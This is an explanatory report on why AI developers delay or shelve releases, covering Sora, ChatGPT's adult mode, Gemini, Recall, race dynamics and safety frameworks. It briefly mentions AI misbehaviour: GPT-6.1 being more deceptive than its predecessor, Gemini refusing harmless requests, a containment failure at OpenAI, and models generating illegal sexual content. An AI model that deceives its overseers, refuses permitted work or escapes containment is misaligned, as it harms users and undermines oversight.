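Sora may return in another form. In October 2026, OpenAI was negotiating to hand it to a startup founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former finance chief of Dropbox. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reported that the startup would sell it as a tool for professional filmmakers. The two sides had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model's weights.

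### Media Manager

In May 2024, well before Sora 2, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a general opt-out tool that would let creators identify their works and say whether OpenAI could use them in training. It aimed to have the tool "in place by 2025". The following month, OpenAI (2024) told the US Copyright Office that it planned to launch Media Manager in early 2025 and offer it to copyright owners worldwide.

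OpenAI had not released its opt-out tool by the start of 2025. It had last commented in August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a TechCrunch report in which a former employee said, "I don't think it was a priority." It is unclear whether OpenAI ever finished the tool.

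BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI released the reasoning model o1, the first public version of Sora and the writing tool Canvas while Media Manager was still unavailable. The company had not promised to hold any product until Media Manager was ready, so missing the date hurt its credibility somewhat but did not reduce its sales.

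The tool might have disappointed creators even if it had been released on time. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for AI companies to license their training data, argued that most creators would never hear of it, but that OpenAI would still use it to defend taking their work. An opt-out also has no effect on models already trained on a work, unless the developer retrains them.

### What each course cost

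| | Delay before launch | Objections | Licences for the model | Features lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 in China | None reported | Letters from five studios and the MPA | None announced | Realistic faces and protected characters, at least temporarily; some harmless requests |
| Seedance 2.0 elsewhere | Short, according to unnamed sources | Senators' demand for a shutdown | None announced | Videos made from real faces; protected characters |
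| Sora 2 | None reported | Protests from studios, agencies and unions | Disney deal, never completed | Characters whose owners withheld permission |

Neither company licensed characters before launching, and Sora's history suggests why a developer might not. OpenAI announced the Disney deal ten weeks after Sora 2's launch and expected the characters to appear in early 2026. Waiting for them would have delayed the launch by at least three months, and OpenAI would still have had only one company's characters and no actors' likenesses. It would have had to negotiate separately with every other studio.

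A developer also bargains from a weaker position before launch, when a copyright owner can refuse a deal without giving up anything that already exists. Once millions of people are using the product, the owner has to consider the revenue a deal might bring and the copying that may continue without one. This gives developers a reason to launch before making a deal, which owners can reasonably resent.

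### Whether copyright stops launches

Copyright lawsuits have rarely kept a major AI product off the market. Suno, which makes songs from written descriptions, faced nine music copyright cases in three American courts in late November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, but its v6 model was already out. Musicians in a class action had just added examples from v6 to their complaint. That complaint is based on their rights in their own identities and a biometric privacy law, not on copyright, so copyright licences would not settle the case.

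A copyright lawsuit can last long enough for a developer to release several models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the day before it asked a New York court to rule in its favor in the newspapers' lawsuit. Disney and other studios sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025, and in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about which claims the court should hear (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

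A company that launches a product and defends itself in court may still have to pay damages later or obey an order to stop, like the one the Munich court issued over song lyrics. A developer that treats an undecided case as permission may be adding to its liability with every release.

The products on the market are also a biased sample. If a company's lawyers quietly cancel a music generator, nobody sues over it and few people hear of it. Google said it was withholding MusicLM, but most companies have no reason to announce such a decision. Companies must have stopped more launches over copyright than the public knows about.

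Seedance 2.0 is the clearest recent case of copyright delaying a launch, and the pressure came from studios' letters rather than a court order. The studios were few, well funded and could coordinate easily, and anyone could recognize their characters in a clip. ByteDance also had American businesses to protect. The thousands of novelists whose books are in a language model's training data have none of these advantages, except when a famous author sues.

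ByteDance could probably have avoided much of the dispute by building its filters earlier. It had a filtered version ready for CapCut within six weeks of the Chinese launch, and it could have guessed which characters users would ask for without the studios' letters. SpongeBob, who appeared in the unauthorized Seedance videos, had caused the same problem for Sora 2 more than four months earlier. Earlier filters would have left only the complaint about training, which filtering outputs could not fix.

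## Handling public controversy around a launch

Copyright law gave Hollywood studios a legal claim against ByteDance. People also object to AI products they find offensive, intrusive or bad for children, and often no law or safety framework determines whether the developer should wait. OpenAI's capability thresholds, for example, cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI research, but not erotica.

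These disputes tend to follow a similar course. Someone posts an example or publishes a finding, and it spreads. The company investigates whether it shows a real defect, and may withdraw or postpone the feature in the meantime. It then makes changes and either brings the feature back or drops it.

How a company can respond to a controversy depends largely on whether the product has a defect. If the company can reproduce the reported behavior and its designers never intended it, engineers can try to fix it. But if people object to the design itself, the company has to change its plans or accept the criticism. The controversy over OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT involved both problems.

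### ChatGPT's adult mode

In a May 2024 document on how its models should behave, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer sexual content "in age-appropriate contexts", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Sam Altman still sounded wary in August 2025. When an interviewer asked him for a decision that had been good for the world but bad for OpenAI's position, he replied that the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

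On 14 October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes him explaining that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems.

The announcement came at a bad time. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old boy had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's conversational warmth had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI responded in September with plans for parental controls and a system to estimate users' ages, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). It had also introduced a council of outside advisers on wellbeing hours before Altman's post, which surprised his own staff.

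The investor Mark Cuban, one of the critics, said he objected to children forming relationships with a chatbot without their parents' knowledge, not to pornography. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", and the company continued with its plan.

| When OpenAI spoke | Expected launch | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | December 2025 | |
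| December 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Age prediction needed to improve |
| Early March 2026 | No date | Other work mattered more to more users; internal concerns and technical problems also played a part |
| 26 March 2026 | On hold indefinitely | OpenAI wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment |

The December reason comes from Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*, and the last reason comes from The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* that OpenAI had not ruled out adult mode, which still had no launch date.

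### Estimating who is an adult

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and how their use changes over time. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the restrictions for minors. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

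OpenAI's system for identifying minors made too many mistakes to reliably keep them out of an erotic chatbot. At one point it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so at that rate some 12 million would have passed as adults. If only one in a hundred of those had asked for erotica, that would still be 120,000 children a week. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

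A developer can make an age-estimation system stricter by having it treat more doubtful cases as minors, which lets fewer children through but restricts more adults. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026. If roughly 800 million of them were adults, wrongly restricting 5% of those adults would affect 40 million people. They would notice the mistake and could correct it with a selfie, but a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to report it.

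OpenAI could instead have required proof of age from everyone who wanted the mode, as "verified adults" seemed to promise. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company relied on prediction rather than firm identity checks. Proof of age would have made the 12% figure much less important, but people would have had to provide an identity document or a photograph of their face before having sexual conversations, and many would reasonably refuse.

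### The objections an age check could not answer

In discussions with OpenAI in January 2026, the company's eight wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. They expected minors to get around the age check and thought erotica could make users unhealthily dependent on the chatbot. One adviser pointed to people who had died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI told the advisers it would go ahead anyway.

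Some employees shared these worries, warning of compulsive use, increasingly extreme conversations, and the chatbot replacing real relationships. These harms could affect adults even if OpenAI's age checks worked perfectly. OpenAI fired a vice president of product policy who had told colleagues that she opposed the mode. Futurism reported that the company accused her of sex discrimination, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

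OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers trained them on explicit material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI planned to allow only text at first, with no erotic images, voice or video. This reduced the possible harm, particularly from fake pictures of real people, but did not address illegal scenarios in text.

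### Why OpenAI put the mode on hold

Public criticism alone did not stop the project, since OpenAI kept working on it for five months after the October outcry. OpenAI missed the December date and the one after that because neither the age check nor the content filters worked well enough. These delays were still connected to the controversy, because Cuban and others had raised concerns about children and OpenAI could not yet keep children out.

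The indefinite hold is harder to explain. OpenAI said it wanted research, and a serious study of emotional attachment would take a long time. But investors had also asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web. xAI's Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children and, even after a fix, sexualized images of people without their consent. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that the scandal alarmed OpenAI's investors.

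Outside experts disagreed about the main cause. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology emphasized growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania saw the retreat as "simply a pure business decision", like the closure of Sora, at a time when OpenAI did not want to frighten potential investors.

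Hurwitz's explanation fits the timing better. OpenAI closed Sora and scaled back shopping in ChatGPT within days of shelving adult mode, and the shopping feature had drawn no protests. But public pressure still affected the business decision, because investors would have worried much less about a product that nobody objected to. The controversy probably did more to turn a delay of a few months into an indefinite one than to cause the first delay.

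### Three disputes from 2024

Controversy had disrupted launches by Google and Microsoft two years earlier. OpenAI also faced a dispute that year over a voice in ChatGPT, although the delay that followed had other stated causes.

| Product | Date the company first gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Images of people in Google's Gemini | Return within a few weeks of late February 2024 | Return announced on 28 August 2024, for paying users first |
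| Microsoft's Recall | 18 June 2024 | General release from 25 April 2025 |
| ChatGPT's new voice mode | Small test in late June 2024 | Test from 30 July; release to all Plus subscribers from 24 September |

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and got some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. The next day a senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

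The evidence that controversy caused this suspension is very strong. The feature was already on sale, pictures that users had made with it spread, and within days Google gave the inaccuracies as its reason. The feature returned six months later with Imagen 3, a newer image model, after what Google described as technical improvements and more testing. Google continued to block realistic pictures of identifiable people and all pictures of children.

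These changes addressed the historical errors, though Google published no error rates from before and after. They could not settle the political argument over the pictures, because people who agree that a picture of a German soldier in 1943 should be historically accurate may still disagree about who should appear in a picture of a doctor.

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that users can search for something they saw earlier. Britain's data protection regulator began asking questions within days. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then showed that Recall kept the text from these screenshots in a database that malware could easily read and steal.

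On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, and would add encryption and an identity check. Six days later it cancelled the broad release planned for 18 June. Microsoft then missed an October date for releasing the feature to volunteer testers, who got it in November. The general release began just over ten months late. The link between the criticism and the delay is strong, because Microsoft said it was responding to feedback and the changes closely matched Beaumont's findings. The later delays may have had more to do with ordinary engineering.

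By then Recall processed its data in a protected part of the computer's memory, and people could remove the feature. These changes dealt with most of the security complaint, but they did not help someone whose private messages appeared on a friend's screen, since only the friend had agreed to use Recall. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its Windows app by default.

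OpenAI demonstrated a more natural voice mode for ChatGPT on 13 May 2024, using a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said Sam Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT the previous September and that she had declined. OpenAI withdrew Sky about a week after the demonstration. The company said it had not meant to imitate Johansson and that another actress had recorded the voice. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired this actress months before Altman approached Johansson.

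Sky had been available in ChatGPT since September 2023, so the dispute led OpenAI to withdraw an existing voice. OpenAI delayed the new voice mode in late June, saying it needed another month to improve how the model detected and refused certain content and to prepare its computers to serve millions of people in real time. Only the timing connects this delay to Johansson's complaint. OpenAI had already withdrawn Sky by then and had other voices it could use.

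When testing began, OpenAI limited the model to four preset voices and blocked output that departed from them. These limits addressed a general concern about imitation, because in rare cases during testing the model had copied the voice of the person speaking to it. They would not have prevented the dispute over Sky, which was itself a preset voice.

### Repairs and symbolic fixes

A symbolic fix shows that the company has responded to a complaint but, unlike a repair, leaves the cause in place. The two can be hard to tell apart in an announcement, so it helps to ask what would happen if the critic repeated the original demonstration.

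If Microsoft had only turned Recall off by default, fewer people would have been at risk, but Beaumont could still have read the database of anyone who turned it on. Microsoft fixed that problem by protecting the data. The new default was still useful because it addressed a separate complaint, that Microsoft was recording people who had never asked for it.

Suspending a feature can prevent harm while engineers work on a repair, but it doesn't fix the underlying problem. Google's suspension immediately stopped the offensive pictures, but it also stopped all harmless pictures of people. Withdrawing Sky ended the use of the disputed voice but did not settle how closely a hired actor's voice may resemble that of a celebrity who has refused the job. If OpenAI's account is right, it had no technical fault to repair, and the withdrawal was a concession.

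OpenAI can repair adult mode's age check and filters, and outsiders could test both. But nobody yet knows what change would prevent dependence, so research is a sensible response if OpenAI carries it out and publishes the results. Announcing a study and then launching adult mode before it finished would be a symbolic fix.

Meanwhile, to address the complaint about children, OpenAI introduced a separate version of the chatbot in August 2026 for users who say they are under 18 or whose age its system estimates to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The company also began reporting tests of how its models handle sensitive requests from minors.

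*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported in October that the child safety group Common Sense Media had tested the new version and found that its protections were not working as promised. The group said the chatbot had failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These failures are separate from the errors in age prediction. A better age check would put more teenagers in the restricted version, but their protection would still depend on how well that version's safeguards work.

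## Judging the reasons developers give for a delay

OpenAI said it was shelving ChatGPT's adult mode to do more research, but one outside expert thought the company was just protecting its business. Delays over safety attract similar doubts. A developer may cite safety when it is actually short of chips or hoping for a better share price. Even a developer that sincerely fears a danger may achieve nothing by waiting if a rival sells an equivalent model.

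### Arguments for waiting

A delay can give cyber defenders time to prepare, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI argues in its policy paper on cyber defence that the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI helps defenders more than attackers.

The developer can also use the time to improve the product. OpenAI spent part of the month before Astra's release attacking its own safeguards and fixing the weaknesses it found. Such a delay can be worthwhile even if nobody outside the company does anything.

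Another argument for delay is that a release is harder to undo. A developer that waits can still release the model next month, but it cannot reverse an attack that its model has already made possible. The argument is strongest for open weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are published. It depends on the developer expecting to learn something while it waits, such as new test results, because otherwise the decision will be just as hard in a month.

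A delay may influence other companies, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 did. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's August 2026 pause a positive sign and a possible guide for others. She thought developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, which may be longer or shorter than any fixed period.

### Arguments against waiting

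The most common objection is that rivals will release their models anyway. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and AISI found the model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to approved users. Once those weights were public, Anthropic's restriction did much less to keep that level of hacking ability from criminals.

Users also lose whatever the model would have done for them, including finding flaws in their own software.

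A careful developer may also lose influence. It needs revenue to fund safety research, it needs strong models to study, and governments may listen less to a company that has fallen behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes this argument and warns that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The events of 2026 give this last argument little support when a delay is short, though a year-long pause might be very different. OpenAI paused training twice and still had one of the strongest models at the end of the year. Anthropic itself wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

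### When waiting reduces harm

A delay protects people from misuse only while attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere, and only if someone uses the time to make the eventual release safer. Otherwise the same attacks happen later or with a rival's model.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose that attackers would carry out 120 serious attacks in the first year after they get a model of a certain strength from any developer. While the model is held back, defenders repair 10% of the original flaws each month, which prevents 12 attacks. Users also lose as much from each month of waiting as they would from 8 attacks. For simplicity, defenders stop making repairs once attackers have the model.

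| What happens | Attacks prevented | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer waits four months, and no rival appears | 48 | 32 | +16 |
| The developer waits four months, but nobody repairs anything | 0 | 32 | −32 |
| A rival releases a comparable model after one month, but the developer waits all four | 12 | 32 | −20 |
| A rival releases a comparable model after one month, and the developer then releases too | 12 | 8 | +4 |

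A developer should therefore reconsider a delay when a rival catches up. (Users could switch to the rival's model at that point, so the cost of waiting longer would probably be lower than the table assumes.)

In this example, a month's delay is worthwhile only if defenders repair more than about 7% of the flaws. In the first six and a half weeks of Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers had confirmed fixes for about 6% of Anthropic's reported findings, or roughly 4% a month. At that pace, each month of delay would prevent about five attacks, but its drawbacks would be equivalent to eight. Mozilla, which has its own security staff, worked much faster, so the same delay can be worthwhile for one group of defenders and not for another.

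The condition about rivals matters less for other kinds of harm. An agent that deletes its users' files harms the people who choose it, so withholding it helps them if the alternatives are safer. A songwriter can also object to a model that copies her lyrics even if other models do the same.

### A model of the race

Developers can all prefer a careful industry and still cut corners because they fear losing to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how strong this pressure would be in a simplified race to build the first very powerful AI.

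In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

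The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added a risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

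*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

with *s* limited to 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them and when they are more hostile. They take more when *μ* is large, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The researchers also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

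| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These results follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Surprisingly, the safest case is the one in which teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level proportional to its lead over the second team (Δ/*e*, where Δ is the lead).

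Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, they make it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins. To make the race safer, Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams merge, build trust, or agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium.

Unlike the teams in the model, real developers release many AI models and can learn from each one. Several developers can succeed at once, and a company that loses this year's race can win next year's. In the model, precautions never help a team win, whereas a real customer might choose a product because it is safer. The model explains well why a developer's lead affects its willingness to wait, but it cannot show how large that effect is in practice.

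### How developers wrote competition into their rules

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

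OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes in the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it. Their concern is reasonable because the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of its least careful serious rival. However, the conditions limit the damage. If two companies had the same clause, neither could go below the other, so they could not keep lowering their standards in turn unless a third company lowered its own first.

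Competition can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. Unlike the clause, the rules for this judgement do not require a public announcement, so outsiders might never learn how much a rival's release influenced the decision.

OpenAI was still using the framework when it rated Astra in September 2026, but the clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the document.

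Anthropic made a larger change when it dropped the commitment to pause that had been in its policy since the first version in 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

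The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good overall |
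| It has strong evidence that one competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment closely resembles the result for a leading team in the race model, since Anthropic promises to be careful as long as it leads. Neither commitment to delay applies when several developers are level and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic considers most likely to cause trouble. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

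thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. He preferred an open retreat to quietly breaking the old promise. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to, and in November it chose to delay its next model. OpenAI slowed Astra under a written rule. A company can evidently be careful with or without a binding commitment, but a commitment lets outsiders predict what it will do when being careful is expensive.

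### The race to the top

Dario Amodei's case for building powerful models at all depends on the influence a careful company can have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can show that responsible practices are possible and then use competition to spread them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He rejects the interpretation that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

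Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He is disputing the race model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down.

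There is some evidence that a careful company can raise its competitors' standards. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. GovAI says that safety frameworks of this kind became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that competition can also lead a careful company to lower its standards.

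Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy, since a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's motives from that time. If his account is right, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, but the race began within months anyway. The episode therefore supports both his claim of restraint and the objection that rivals will not wait.

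Many people no longer accept the strategy. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and the organizers also cited its abandoned commitment to pause. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

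Anthropic may have improved other companies' practices, and it has almost certainly made them move faster. The dispute over its total effect depends on how the industry would have developed without it, which nobody can observe.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until at least January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company would use the time to make its weights harder to steal and improve the model's alignment, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also described a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

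*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Anthropic's own wait is probably shorter because a company that waits alone risks falling behind its competitors. Sam Altman had raised the same worry in September, when he told OpenAI's staff that competitors might refuse to join a slowdown, according to Siddiqui.

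### Is it publicity?

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its power. Altman has called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", though he runs Anthropic's main competitor. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a detailed case for this view based on timing. Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier research on 4 June 2026 and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days later.

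The June call is weak evidence of a safety motive because Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making it, and a company seeking attention would have done the same. Anthropic had said that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, so launching its models was consistent with its argument.

The restriction on Mythos Preview is harder to dismiss. Bau, a researcher who had considered the GPT-2 delay to be theatre, argued that OpenAI had nothing at stake in 2019, whereas Anthropic was giving up real money in 2026 during fierce competition. Giving up money doesn't by itself show that a company's concern is sincere, since companies also pay for advertising. Confirmation of the danger by people outside the company is more useful evidence. Mozilla confirmed and fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, and AISI's tests later supported OpenAI's rating of Astra, so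 either company would have risked embarrassment by exaggerating.

Delays that a company never announces are also difficult to explain as publicity. The public learned only from Zico Kolter's court testimony that his committee had often delayed OpenAI's models. OpenAI did announce that it had dropped GPT-6.1, and some people praised the decision. But it had to say that its new model was more deceptive than the old one, which a company seeking publicity would probably not choose to do.

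### Is it a shortage of chips, or the cost of serving the model?

A company short of computing power can ration a product by raising the price, limiting how much each customer uses, or turning away new customers. The shortage gives it no commercial reason to block hacking requests while answering equally long questions about cooking. If capacity were the problem, the delay should end when new chips arrive, whether or not the safeguards have passed their tests.

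OpenAI's conduct over Astra mostly fits a safety motive. It spent large amounts of computing power attacking its own safeguards and monitoring its strongest models. A company delaying Astra to save computing power would have avoided both. OpenAI then released the model even though it lacked the capacity to serve everyone, and dealt with the shortage by closing ChatGPT Pro to new subscribers.

The reason for the pause in training that began on 20 September is less clear, because stopping a training run can free chips for customers, and OpenAI had closed those subscriptions less than two weeks earlier. But the pause began after a specific containment failure and ended after OpenAI had added new barriers, which a shortage of chips would not explain. Customers may have benefited even if the failure was the reason for the pause, and records of how OpenAI used the freed chips during those 11 days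 would show whether they did.

The cost of running Mythos Preview probably played some part in Anthropic's plans for it. In a draft announcement that leaked before the launch, Anthropic described the model as very expensive to run and said it was working to make the model more efficient before any general release. Nine weeks passed before the public got Fable 5, and Anthropic may have needed some of that time to reduce costs.

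The June release provides a better test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their cyber safeguards, so they should cost about the same to run. Concern about hacking, unlike serving cost, can therefore explain why Anthropic sold one to everybody and kept the other for approved users.

### Is it about selling shares?

Anthropic confidentially filed for a public share sale on 1 June 2026, three days before it called for a slowdown. Fudan University argues that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic stand out to investors, and that the company's evidence of rapid progress also shows them its technical leadership.

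Events that happen close together can have unrelated causes. In June, Altman told OpenAI's staff at one meeting that the government had asked for a limited launch of GPT-5.6 and that the company was leaning towards postponing its initial public offering to 2027. According to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026), OpenAI was considering the postponement for financial reasons: it was spending heavily and feared weak demand from ordinary investors after SpaceX's shares lost most of their early gains.

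Anthropic's November delay came after its shares had started trading, so it could not have helped with their initial sale. But existing shareholders benefit from a higher price, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been rewarding caution, and may also have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. In either case, the rise makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice than if the price had fallen.

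Anthropic's use of the time should be more informative. Amodei said the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. This takes staff away from other work and is useful only if the safety and security work gets done. An investor-driven delay would probably end as soon as shareholders became impatient. Extending the pause in January because of poor test results, despite a falling share price, would be strong evidence of a safety motive.

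Companies may also delay a release to keep their staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's August pause was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but he also argued that more researchers would have left without it. Keeping staff is a commercial motive, but a pause helps with that only because the researchers care about safety. Amodei hopes the same pressure will spread good practices.

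A developer can have several of these motives at once, and a partly selfish delay can still protect people if the developer uses the time well. Motives matter more for predicting the developer's next decision. A company that delayed one release because its staff, customers and investors all approved may not delay another if they want it immediately.

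## Disclosing a delay

Outsiders can assess a developer's motives for a delay only if they know what it delayed and why. Developers mostly decide for themselves how much of this to publish. Some give a date and a test result, while others say little more than that they are being careful.

### What an informative announcement contains

A reader who wants to understand a delay, or to check later whether the company kept its word, needs to know:

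- what the company has delayed: training, use by its own staff, or public release
- the original date, without which nobody can calculate the length of the delay
- what the company found, such as a failed test or a security incident
- what has to happen before the work resumes
- who decides whether it has happened
- who outside the company can check

OpenAI's announcements about Astra do fairly well on this list. The company named the model, the suspected ability and the rule it was applying, but it never gave an earlier launch date.

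Companies are often vaguest about the condition for resuming a release. An evaluator can test whether a company kept a promise to wait until its classifiers block 99% of a fixed set of attacks, but not whether it kept a promise to wait until it is satisfied.

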